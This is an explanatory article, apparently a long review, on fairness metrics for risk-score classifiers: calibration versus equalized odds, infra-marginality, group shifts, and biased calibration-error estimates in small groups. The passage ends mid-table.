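The theorems apply when calibration and equal error rates are both required of the same output, either the scores or the flags. They don't settle whether the scores can be calibrated while the flags derived from them satisfy equalized odds. Many people took the theorems to mean that a calibrated score must lead to unequal error rates, which Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) call a misconception in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*.

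*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) proves that a calibrated score can often produce equal error rates across groups, even with one threshold for everybody. A set of flags can come from a calibrated score with threshold t if and only if, in every group, PPV is at least t and NPV is above 1 − t. The proof constructs such a score by assigning each flagged person their group's PPV and each unflagged person one minus their group's NPV.

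For the example classifier, the recipe gives these scores:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Group B | 0.84 | 0.13 |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 0.3 reproduces the original flags, which satisfy equalized odds. But the scores are not balanced, because people with the outcome have an average score of 0.38 in group A and 0.70 in group B. The flags' PPV also has to differ between the groups because their base rates differ.

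The threshold has to lie between 0.13 and 0.47. If a wrong flag were as harmful as a missed case, the right threshold would be 0.5, and the recipe would fail because flagged members of A fall below it. Raising specificity to just over 91% in both groups would fix that. In general, more informative data make it easier to meet both requirements.

Reich and Vijaykumar also give a method for finding the most accurate scores that meet both requirements. On COMPAS, it removed the gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They then simulated a lender using data from an American household survey, where the outcome was the ability to pay rent, mortgage and bills. With the most accurate scores overall, 79.5% of reliable payers with higher education would get a loan, against 66.1% of those without. The adjusted scores made this 72.7% for both groups and raised the lender's loss from 0.517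 to 0.532. False positive rates were allowed to differ in this test. Leaving sensitive features out of the model lowered the two percentages to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss to 0.591.

The adjustment also has a less visible effect: it makes scores coarser than the data allow, partly by moving people at random from one score to another, so two people with identical records can receive different scores. Calibration only guarantees that a score is right on average for the people who receive it, so a developer can report calibrated scores while withholding some of the information the model provides about those people.

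Calibration is also compatible with equal AUROC. Petersen and colleagues construct an example with two groups, whose base rates are one third and two thirds. The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the two ROC curves are identical.

### Approximate equality

Few people would insist that two measures match exactly, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small gaps are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If the three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, define:

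f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. For an error of 1%, f is 0.105, so people with the outcome in A and B would need an average score of at least 0.895. For an error of 5%, f is 0.32, which is more than the 0.30 difference in base rates between A and B, so the theorem no longer constrains their average scores.

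Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a bound that is linear in the gaps. For a score whose average equals the base rate in each group, it implies:

base-rate difference × average distance between score and outcome ≤ larger gap in average scores

The two gaps on the right are the differences between A and B in the average score of people with the outcome and in the average score of people without it. If neither gap exceeds 0.05, scores in both groups must be within 0.05/0.30 = 0.17 of the outcome on average. This is easy in A, where giving everyone a score of 0.1 already brings the average distance down to 0.18, but hard in B, where giving everyone 0.4 brings it down only to 0.48.

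They also prove a bound for demographic parity and equalized odds:

base-rate difference × (s + c − 1) ≤ gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates

For the example classifier, the left side is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the gap in selection rates is exactly 21 percentage points. No classifier that is equally informative in both groups could have a smaller total. A developer who keeps equalized odds can halve the gap in selection rates only by halving s + c − 1.

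Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They suppose that gaps of up to γ are acceptable in FPR, FNR and accuracy, and ask which pairs of FPR and FNR are then possible. If the base rates differ by d, the possible pairs make up this fraction of all pairs:

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

Suppose accuracy, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) may each differ between two groups by at most γ. If the groups' base rates differ by d, that difference alone changes accuracy by d × (FPR − FNR). Allowing for gaps in the error rates as well, FPR and FNR can differ from each other by up to 2γ/d within a group. With a tolerance of five points, 56% of all possible combinations of FPR and FNR fall within this limit when base rates differ by 30 points, and 100% do when they differ by 10.

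These percentages are weak evidence about the conflict that Chouldechova identified, because accuracy is much easier to equalize than PPV. Even if accuracy must match exactly across groups, any classifier whose sensitivity equals its specificity meets the requirement. The formula also includes useless classifiers, such as one with both error rates at 90%.

Bell and colleagues found no such formula for PPV, so they used a computer to count the solutions in whole percentages. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, solutions were plentiful when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They were most common when base rates were near 50%. This may be because Chouldechova's identity depends on the ratio of the groups' odds, which is 1.5 for base rates of 40% and 50% but 2.25 for 10%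 and 20%.

A five-point tolerance can be demanding when base rates are further apart, as in the example groups. If sensitivity is 80% in A and 75% in B, PPV would have to reach about 83% in A and 88% in B to bring the false positive rates within five points of each other, at 1.8% and 6.8%. People without the outcome would still be almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in B as in A.

Bell and colleagues used five real datasets on exams, school performance, loans, diabetes and American households. The datasets gave 32 combinations of an outcome with a characteristic such as sex or race. For each combination, they looked for a list of people to flag that had similar FPR, FNR and PPV in every group, with PPV capped at 70%. In 29 of the 32, they found such a list for at least one list length.

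| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Lengths that worked (share of people flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44% and 49% | All |
| Travel time, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, by sex | 45% and 90% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |

In the diabetes data, selecting fewer people made it easier to keep the measures nearly equal across groups. Bell and colleagues attribute this to PPV, which rises when a calibrated model selects only its highest scores. False positive rates are also usually low in every group when few people are selected, so they cannot differ by many percentage points. A fixed tolerance is then a weaker requirement, since rates of 0.5% and 5% would pass.

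The researchers also chose the lists knowing the true outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that suitable lists exist, but not that a model could find them from people's records alone. Combining characteristics makes the search harder, because the largest difference in base rates among combined groups, such as Black women and white men, is at least as large as the difference between the races or between the sexes.

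### The Pokémon theorem

The results so far concern particular combinations of measures, but the main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola covers any finite checklist of criteria. Each criterion requires the average of some quantity to be the same in two groups, and the quantity can be anything computed from people's features. Demographic parity, for example, uses a quantity that is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. According to the theorem, if the features are distributed differently in the two groups, then even if the groups pass every criterion on the checklist, they fail some other criterion.

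The proof represents each group's distribution as a vector in a space, usually infinite-dimensional, where different distributions have different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion is also a vector, and the gap it measures is its inner product with δ. If the groups pass every criterion on the checklist, δ is perpendicular to all of them. But δ can also serve as a criterion, and if the distributions differ, its inner product with itself is positive, so the groups fail that criterion.

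The theorem assumes that the groups differ, so its more substantial part is the lemma that, for every finite checklist, there are two groups that pass it and still differ. If the features can take infinitely many values and the checklist has m criteria, we can divide some of those values into m + 2 regions and shift probability between them. The m criteria, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, give m + 1 equations in m + 2 unknowns, so some nonzero shift satisfies them all. For instance, two groups might have equal selection rates at a threshold of 0.3 and very different ones at 0.6.

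This result shows that a finite checklist cannot establish that two distributions are identical. Unlike the earlier impossibility results, it applies even when base rates are equal, and it does not show that any criteria conflict. Identical distributions are far more than most people require of a fair classifier. Many narrower properties need only a short checklist, such as equalized odds for flags, which takes two criteria.

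The extra criterion that fails may also not matter to anyone. In census data on the incomes of men and women, the criterion built from δ was most closely related to hours worked. A difference in working hours between the two groups does not by itself show that a model treats either of them badly. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether such a difference matters depends on the decision.

They also measured how much a well-chosen checklist leaves undetected. They first used the criteria that best detect differences in general, chosen without looking at how the groups differed. Reducing the undetected share of the squared length of δ to 10% took 12 of these criteria in the census data, 2 in the COMPAS data and 30 in a second census dataset. When they instead equalized the averages of the input features one at a time in the first census dataset, reaching 10% took 34 features in column order,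 but 4 when they started with the feature that differed most.

A last result links checklists to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If a calibrated score passes the best m criteria for equal score distributions among people with the same outcome, its average distance from the outcome is at most:

1 / (√(m + 1) × base-rate difference)

As m grows, the score must therefore approach perfection, but the bound tightens very slowly. For the 30-point difference between A and B, the bound needs 48 criteria to drop below 0.48, the value a constant score already achieves in B.

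## Does a gap in sensitivity or specificity show that the model is worse for one group?

A gap in sensitivity or specificity does not by itself show that the model is worse for one group. Neither measure changes with the base rate alone, but both depend on how risk varies within a group. A model can therefore have large gaps in both even if it gives everyone exactly the right score.

### Correct scores with unequal error rates

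Suppose everyone in two groups has a risk of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7, and a model's scores match these risks exactly. The model flags people with scores of 0.5 or more, which is the best threshold if a wrong flag is as harmful as a missed case.

| Per 100 people | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.1 | 70 | 30 |
| Risk 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| Risk 0.7 (flagged) | 10 | 40 |
| Have the outcome | 22 | 43 |
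| Flagged and have the outcome | 7 | 28 |
| Flagged but do not have it | 3 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 32% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 21% |
| PPV | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.78 |

In the first group, 22 of every 100 people have the outcome, but only 7 of them have a score of 0.7. The model misses the other 15 because most people with records like theirs do not have the outcome. In the second group, 28 of the 43 people with the outcome have a score of 0.7. The model ranks people about equally well in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in either group.

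Even groups with equal base rates can have such gaps. If 80 of 100 people had a risk of 0.1 and 20 had a risk of 0.7, 22 would have the outcome, as in the first group. Sensitivity would be 64% instead of 32%, because nobody's risk would be just below the threshold.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. A decision-maker's standard shows in how they treat people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including the many people far from the margin, so they can differ between groups even when the standard is the same.

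Comparisons between groups can also suggest bias against the wrong group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two imaginary towns where police search drivers for contraband. Red drivers have the same search rate and hit rate (the share of searches that find something) in both towns, and so do blue drivers. The usual tests therefore suggest discrimination against red drivers in both towns. But in one town, police search blue drivers once the chance of finding contraband reaches 25%, and red drivers only at 30%, so blue drivers face the harsher standard.

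When we compare sensitivity and specificity directly between groups, we assume that people with the outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and that people without it do too. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated scores cannot meet this condition when base rates differ, unless they predict the outcome perfectly.

### The argument for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023) that gaps in error rates reflect the shapes of risk distributions more than the quality of decisions. In their example, if catching diabetes early is worth 50 times the cost of a blood test, the test is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 2% risk. That threshold is best for each person and for the population as a whole, as long as costs and benefits don't vary between people, there are enough tests for everyone,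 and one person's test doesn't affect anyone else.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined how this affects error rates by estimating diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 American adults. The base rate was 11% among Asian Americans and 9% among white Americans. Screening everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, as medical recommendations suggest, means screening 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it.

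Overall screening rates would be 81% for Asian Americans and 69% for white Americans. To bring both to 75%, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. This would deny a useful test to some Asian Americans at fairly high risk and give a needless one to some white Americans at low risk, without benefiting either group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that the exceptions are coincidences that a tiny change in the distributions would undo. The theorem is about exact equality, so it does not show that the gaps will be large.

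In the worked example, lowering the first group's threshold to 0.4 would nearly equalize the error rates. The first group's sensitivity would rise to 68% and its false positive rate to 19%, compared with 65% and 21% in the second group. But of the 20 newly flagged people in every 100, 8 have the outcome and 12 do not, so the model would make more mistakes. People in the second group with the same 0.4 risk would still not be flagged.

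Equal error rates do not always reduce accuracy, since a perfect predictor has them too. Matsui Smola and Smola give a lower bound on the mistakes of any decision that satisfies equalized odds, where p is the overall base rate:

share of wrong decisions ≥ (smaller of p and 1 − p) × (1 − gap in selection rates / base-rate difference)

For a perfect predictor, the gap in selection rates equals the base-rate difference, and the bound is zero. The bound rises if the selection rates must also be close. If the two groups in the example are equally large, any classifier that satisfies equalized odds with a selection gap of at most five points makes wrong decisions for at least 25% of people, however good the data. The single threshold makes wrong decisions for 22.5%.

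Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, made the same case about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. In the Florida data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Suppose detention is worthwhile when the risk of such an offence is at least 25%. The least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants with a risk of at least 17% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion of the consequences only makes sense in this order.) White defendants would face too strict a standard, and Black communities would suffer most of the harm from releasing high-risk defendants if most victims of violence know their attacker.

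In these data, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, even though the model ranked defendants by risk about equally well in both groups (AUROC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants). Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk with high-risk defendants and giving them all their average score. The false positive rate fell because the scores bunched around an average below the threshold. It matched the white rate when AUROC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. A tester who compared only false positive rates would have preferred these worse predictions to the original ones.

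In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure how far a classifier departs from a single threshold by the share of people whose decision differs from the one that a common threshold on true risk would give. They call this share the degree of infra-marginality, though the word usually means something else. In the worked example, lowering the first group's threshold to 0.4 raises the share in that group from zero to 20%. In their experiments, stricter group-fairness constraints often increased the share. However, nobody observes true risk, so for the real datasets they had to substitute estimates from a model that used every available feature.

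### Calibrated scores that disadvantage a group

The case for a single threshold requires scores that use the available information well, and calibration does not guarantee this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants. Within each ZIP code, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants live mostly in areas where defaults are common. If the bank scores applicants by ZIP code alone, its scores are calibrated for both groups. It can still refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many it would accept if it also used what it knows about their finances. American banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal.

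In the worked example, a lender could give everyone in the second group the group's average risk, 0.43, and that score would be calibrated. If the lender refuses anyone with a score of 0.4 or more, it refuses the entire group, including the 30% whose risk is only 0.1. Comparing AUROCs would reveal the problem, because a score that is the same for everyone has an AUROC of 0.5.

Careless errors in data can harm a group in the same way as deliberate discrimination. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added errors to the ages and body mass indexes of Asian patients, the patients' estimated risks moved toward the average. The scores remained calibrated, but the share of Asian patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%, so many more would have had unnecessary tests.

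### What to expect from the best possible model

Pfohl and colleagues work out which gaps the best possible predictor would have, given why the groups differ. They describe these reasons with causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The features (the recorded facts that the model uses) may cause the outcome, as smoking causes cancer, or result from it, as symptoms result from a disease. In these graphs, some unrecorded factor, such as living conditions, differs between groups and affects the features or the outcome, but group membership is not itself a cause.

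Groups can differ in four basic ways. Under covariate shift, one group might be older, but people of the same age have the same risk in both groups. Under outcome shift, the groups have the same age distribution, but one has a higher risk at a given age for some unrecorded reason. Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms in both. Under presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but has different symptoms.

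The best predictor also depends on whether the model can use group membership as a feature. The table lists what each type of difference guarantees.

| Difference between groups | Best model without group membership | Best model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Calibration by group | Calibration by group |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Calibration by group |
| Label shift | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
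| Presentation shift | Neither | Calibration by group |

Only one of the eight cells contains equalized odds, and even there it is no longer guaranteed if the model can use group membership. Suppose the only feature is a medical test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both of the original example groups, A (9,500 people, base rate 10%) and B (500 people, base rate 40%). Of the 1,805 people who test positive, 920 have the outcome, so without group membership the best model gives everyone with a positive test a score of 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags them all, so its error rates are the same in both groups. With group membership, the best model gives positive tests a score of 0.47 in A and 0.84 in B, both correct. It then flags nobody in A, so sensitivity there falls to zero, even though the model is slightly more accurate overall.

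Leaving group membership out of a model can cause the opposite problem, as in diabetes screening. Asian Americans have a higher risk of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that when a model without race gave a score of 1.5%, the actual risk was about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. A single threshold at that score would therefore screen white patients at a lower actual risk than Asian patients.

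### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a particular difference between groups explains a gap, which they call controlled evaluation. The tester chooses a control variable, which can be the features, the outcome or the score. The tester then reweights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in one group, and calculates:

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population

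If T is zero, the distribution of the control variable explains the group's difference from the population. Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of the control variable belongs to the group. A second model usually has to estimate this probability. Some other methods divide by it, which can give a few people very large weights.

Suppose the worked example has 100 people from each group. To control for the score, we give a weight of 0.7 to each of the 100 people with a score of 0.1, 0.4 to each of the 50 with a score of 0.4, and 0.2 to each of the 50 with a score of 0.7. The reweighted population then has 70, 20 and 10 people at the three scores, like the first group. Its sensitivity is 32%, so T is zero.

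The meaning of the test depends on the control variable:

- Controlling for the score tests whether people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group.
- Controlling for the features, if the model does not use group membership, tests whether group membership would add any information about the outcome. The features explain performance gaps under covariate shift but not generally otherwise.
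- Controlling for the outcome explains the gaps only under label shift, and only if the model does not use group membership.

The method can't separate a badly fitted model from real differences in the data, a serious limit that Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hospital's model predicts poorly for people over 80 because the training data contained few of them, and most members of one group are over 80. The model predicts equally poorly for everyone of that age, so controlling for age makes the gap between groups disappear. T is zero, but the group still gets worse predictions that better training data could have prevented. Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, because scores as poor as the ZIP code scores can pass.

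The test also works poorly if the features almost reveal which group a person belongs to. The people with large weights are then mostly members of that group, so the test compares the group with itself and T will be close to zero.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. They compared models that didn't use group membership, models that did, and separate models for each group. Using group membership generally improved the models' predictions, except under covariate shift or where the features already revealed the group. Sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse, but net benefit, which weighs both kinds of error, improved.

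Their label-shift simulation had one feature and base rates of 50% and 10%. Its formulas imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, the best model without group membership has a sensitivity of 72% in both groups. Adding group membership raises sensitivity to 84% in the group with the 50% base rate and lowers it to 46% in the other, but accuracy rises in both. So a change that makes a model more accurate for both groups can also create a 38-point gap in sensitivity.

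They then used Californian census records to predict whether a worker earns more than $50,000 and whether a low-income person under 66 has public health insurance.

| Group | People, income task | Base rate | People, insurance task | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
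| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |

The features explained much of the difference in performance between groups on the income task, and adding race and ethnicity helped only a little. But on the insurance task, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

The smallest group, "Other", makes up less than 1% of the income data and combines several Indigenous and Pacific Islander populations. When the model did not use race and ethnicity, the same score corresponded to a different probability of the predicted income outcome for this group than for everyone else. Adding them to the model did not fix this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the group was too small for the shared model to fit it well. This is plausible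 but uncertain, because the causal structure behind the census data is unknown.

All of this assumes that the data represent the population. If inclusion in the data depends only on the features or the group, the best model that uses group membership remains calibrated in the full population. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but people with the same score still have the same risk in every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, people with the same score can have different risks in different groups. In one simulation, the data included 50% of the people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other, and 80% of the people without it in both groups. A person whose true risk is 50% would get a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Test data selected in the same way would make both scores look correct.

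### The case for taking unequal errors seriously

*Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) argues that equality of false positive rates is not a measure of fairness, and that work on its trade-off with calibration wrongly assumes that this equality matters. Many philosophers and lawyers disagree. If a flag means detention, 21 of every 100 people in the worked example's second group who would not reoffend go to jail, compared with 4 of every 100 in the first, and correct scores do not reduce the harm to them.

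The scores are also correct only given the facts someone chose to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the philosopher Grant's argument about "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts default, so poor people who would repay struggle to show that they differ from their neighbours. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that risk distributions will differ whenever base rates do, whichever features a model uses. That is true, but the size of the gap still depends on the features. With perfect information, both error rates would be zero in every group.

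Lazar and Stone, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. The infra-marginality argument doesn't defeat this position, which depends on whether a better model is feasible rather than on whether there is a gap. Improving the model may also involve less of a trade-off than people assume. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports results consistent with earlier work suggesting that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives.

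Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat different ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, agrees that such a difference is a reason to suspect unfairness but denies that it is unfair in itself. The worked example supports this caution, because the first group has 3 false positives for every 15 false negatives and the second has 12 for every 15, even though both errors carry the same weight in both groups.

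The same error may also do more harm to some people than to others. High bail, for example, is a heavier burden for a poor family. Long accepts that groups may need different thresholds when errors harm them to different degrees. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow for this, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The harm also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. A high false positive rate gives a group reason to complain if flagged people go to prison, but perhaps not if they receive helpful services.

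Another objection is that past injustice can contribute to differences in base rates. Discrimination has left Black Americans with less wealth and income on average, so an accurate model of loan repayment may give them worse scores. A bank that acts on those scores extends the effects of that injustice to another part of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hellman's view that this gives the bank a moral reason not to act on the scores, although other reasons can outweigh it. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending, but think it misleading to call a model unfair for identifying those differences accurately. Better statistics won't settle this disagreement because it is about what lenders and courts owe to people whom others have wronged.

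Mismeasured outcomes are a more serious objection, because they undermine the claim that the scores are correct. Courts want to predict crime, but their data record arrests. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of reoffending, and police make an arrest for 80% of offences in one person's group and 40% in the other's. A model that correctly estimates each person's chance of arrest gives them scores of 0.4 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags only the person from the more heavily policed group. The scores are calibrated against arrests, so controlling for the score reveals no problem. Sensitivity and specificity are also unreliable here, because they count reoffenders who were never arrested as people who did not reoffend.

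Corbett-Davies and Goel call this kind of error perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where the racial mix of people arrested is close to that in victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. Drug arrests are less reliable, since police are more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic people than white people for the same drug offences. A tester therefore needs evidence outside the dataset, such as victim surveys, before attributing a gap in error rates to real differences in risk.

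## How can calibration be compared between a large and a small group?

A score can be calibrated in every group even if base rates differ, so testers often compare groups on calibration. No real score is perfectly calibrated, so they need to measure its calibration error in each group. The most common measure of this error tends to be higher in small groups, even when the score is equally well calibrated in every group.

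### Expected calibration error

This measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Few people share exactly the same score, so the tester first sorts people into bins of similar scores. In each bin, the tester takes the absolute difference between the average score and the fraction of people who have the outcome. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of people in each bin:

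ECE = sum over bins of (people in bin / people in group) × |fraction with the outcome − average score|

Suppose the 500 members of group B receive these scores:

| Bin | People | Average score | Have the outcome | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 250 | 0.20 | 55 (22%) | 2 points |
| Middle | 150 | 0.50 | 69 (46%) | 4 points |
| High | 100 | 0.75 | 76 (76%) | 1 point |

ECE is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.4 percentage points.

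Even a perfectly calibrated score would rarely have an ECE of zero. If 50 people each have a 50% risk, 25 of them will have the outcome on average, but in any one sample it may be 22 or 29. The absolute difference counts a shortfall and an excess alike, so the two cannot cancel out. For n people with risk r, it averages about:

0.8 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

Even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the fraction of people with the outcome differs from the predicted risk by chance. For n people with a predicted risk of p, the average difference is about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/n). The square root is the standard deviation of the fraction, and a normally distributed error is on average 0.8 standard deviations from zero. At a risk of 0.5, the average difference is 1.3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 5.6 points for 50.

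For the three bins above, a perfectly calibrated score would have an average ECE of about 2.7 points by chance, so the observed 2.4 points is no evidence of miscalibration. In a group of 9,500, the size of group A, the same spread of scores would give only about 0.6 points. A tester who compared the two values would think the score was four times worse in the small group.

ECE also depends on the base rate. The term √(r(1 − r)) is 0.30 at a risk of 10% and 0.49 at 40%, so if two groups are equally large, the one with the higher base rate will usually have the higher ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) adds that ECE can be tiny when risks are tiny. If everyone scores 0.001 and the true risk is 0.01, ECE is under one percentage point even though the scores are ten times too low.

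Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the statistical bias of ECE by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. ECE therefore misrepresents small groups most when the score is well calibrated for them. Sutariya and Petersen consider ECE unsuitable for comparing subgroups for this reason.

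### Subtracting the noise and choosing the bins

The noise is easier to remove from squared differences than from absolute ones, because the expected squared difference is simply the squared true error plus the variance of the estimate. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, study a correction from weather forecasting that subtracts an estimate of this variance in each bin:

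corrected squared error = (y − s)² − y(1 − y) / (n − 1)

Here s is the bin's average score, y is the fraction with the outcome and n is the number of people. In group B's middle bin, the squared difference is 0.0016 and the estimated noise is 0.0017, so subtracting the noise leaves slightly less than zero. The weighted average over all three bins is also slightly negative, and a tester would report it as zero. If a group of 9,500 had the same percentages in each bin, the correction would only reduce the square root of the weighted average from 2.6 to 2.5 points.

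Each additional bin adds bias to the uncorrected estimate. The errors that remain after the correction can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel out. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of people needed for a good estimate therefore grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of with the number of bins.

Using very few bins would also reduce the noise, but it can hide real errors. If scores are too high in one half of a bin and too low in the other, the errors cancel out in the bin's average. Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier whose calibration error seemed to be about 2% with 15 bins, but was at least twice that with more bins. But in group B, going from three bins to 15 would raise the ECE expected by chance from 2.7 to about 6 points.

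Bin boundaries also matter. Most programs use bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. When the outcome is rare, nearly everyone falls into the lowest bins, and the others hold too few people to give reliable fractions. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of people, and Roelofs and colleagues found that they consistently reduced the bias.

Another method uses the data to choose the number of bins. People with higher scores should have the outcome more often, so if the outcome is less common in one bin than in the bin below it, the likely cause is chance. The method starts with two bins and adds more until this happens, then uses the last number of bins before it did. A small group usually ends up with fewer bins than a large one. In simulations, this method's estimates were less biased than those from subtracting the noise when the models resembled real image classifiers,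 but more biased when the models were perfectly calibrated.

No correction can make up for having too few cases. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found that, with a 5% risk of false alarm, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. A score could therefore be off by several points in a group the size of B without being flagged by a test.

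### A corrected measure applied to real groups

Petersen and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their measure subtracts the noise and uses as many equal-mass bins as possible, provided that each has at least 10 people and the observed rate never falls from one bin to the next. They tested it on simulated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case the true risk equalled the score, and in the other it equalled the score squared, which made the scores too high by 17 percentage points on average. They ran each case 100 times at several sample sizes. Ordinary ECE with 15 bins was far too high in small samples, especially for the calibrated score. Each approach helped on its own, and the combination did best.

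Petersen and colleagues then applied the measure in two case studies. The first used records of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, 34% of whom reoffended within five years of completing an educational programme. About 930 of the offenders were in the test set. The researchers examined 41 groups defined by sex, age, origin and province, each with at least 100 people in the test set. The model was reasonably well calibrated overall, with an error below 5 points, but the uncertainty in the small groups was so large that they could say almost nothing about whether the model was fair.

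The second study predicted diagnoses of major depression from demographic data in a national registry. It used about 240,000 people for training and 160,000 for testing, with at least 2,000 of the test set in each group. The overall error was below 1 point, but calibration clearly differed between groups and tended to be worse in small ones. Since the measure removes most of the effect of test size, this pattern may be real, perhaps because small groups also supplied less training data.

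This second dataset was built so that half the people in it had depression. The scores are calibrated for a population with a base rate of 50%, so they would greatly overstate the risk in the country as a whole.

### Folding in smooth calibration curves

Medical researchers often replace bins with a smooth calibration curve, which estimates the fraction of people with the outcome at each score. If the score is perfectly calibrated, this fraction equals the score everywhere, so the curve is a diagonal line. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute distance between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by how many people have each score. The ICI has the same problem as ECE.

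Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call the cause "folding" in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*. If the true curve is close to the diagonal, estimates from repeated samples fall on both sides of it. Taking absolute values folds the estimates below the diagonal onto those above, which moves their average away from zero. In their illustration, where the true error is 1 point, the average absolute estimate is 2.5 points. Where the true error is 4.5 points, the average is 4.7, because few estimates fall on the opposite side of the diagonal from the true curve.

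Two kinds of correction have been compared. A plug-in correction treats the estimated error as the true one and subtracts the amount that folding would add to it. It removes too little when the true error is small, because the estimated error is then usually too large. An inversion correction instead finds the true error that would, on average, produce the observed estimate. Global inversion, the version that worked best overall, shrinks the whole curve toward the diagonal by a single factor, which is zero if the ICI is no larger than chance alone would produce.

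The test used data from GUSTO, a trial with 40,830 heart-attack patients, 7.0% of whom died within 30 days. One model was trained on 8,830 patients and another on 500, and both were tested on samples of different sizes from the remaining 32,000. The table gives the average ICI over 100 repetitions, in percentage points, before and after global inversion.

| Patients in test sample | Model trained on 8,830: raw | Corrected | Model trained on 500: raw | Corrected |
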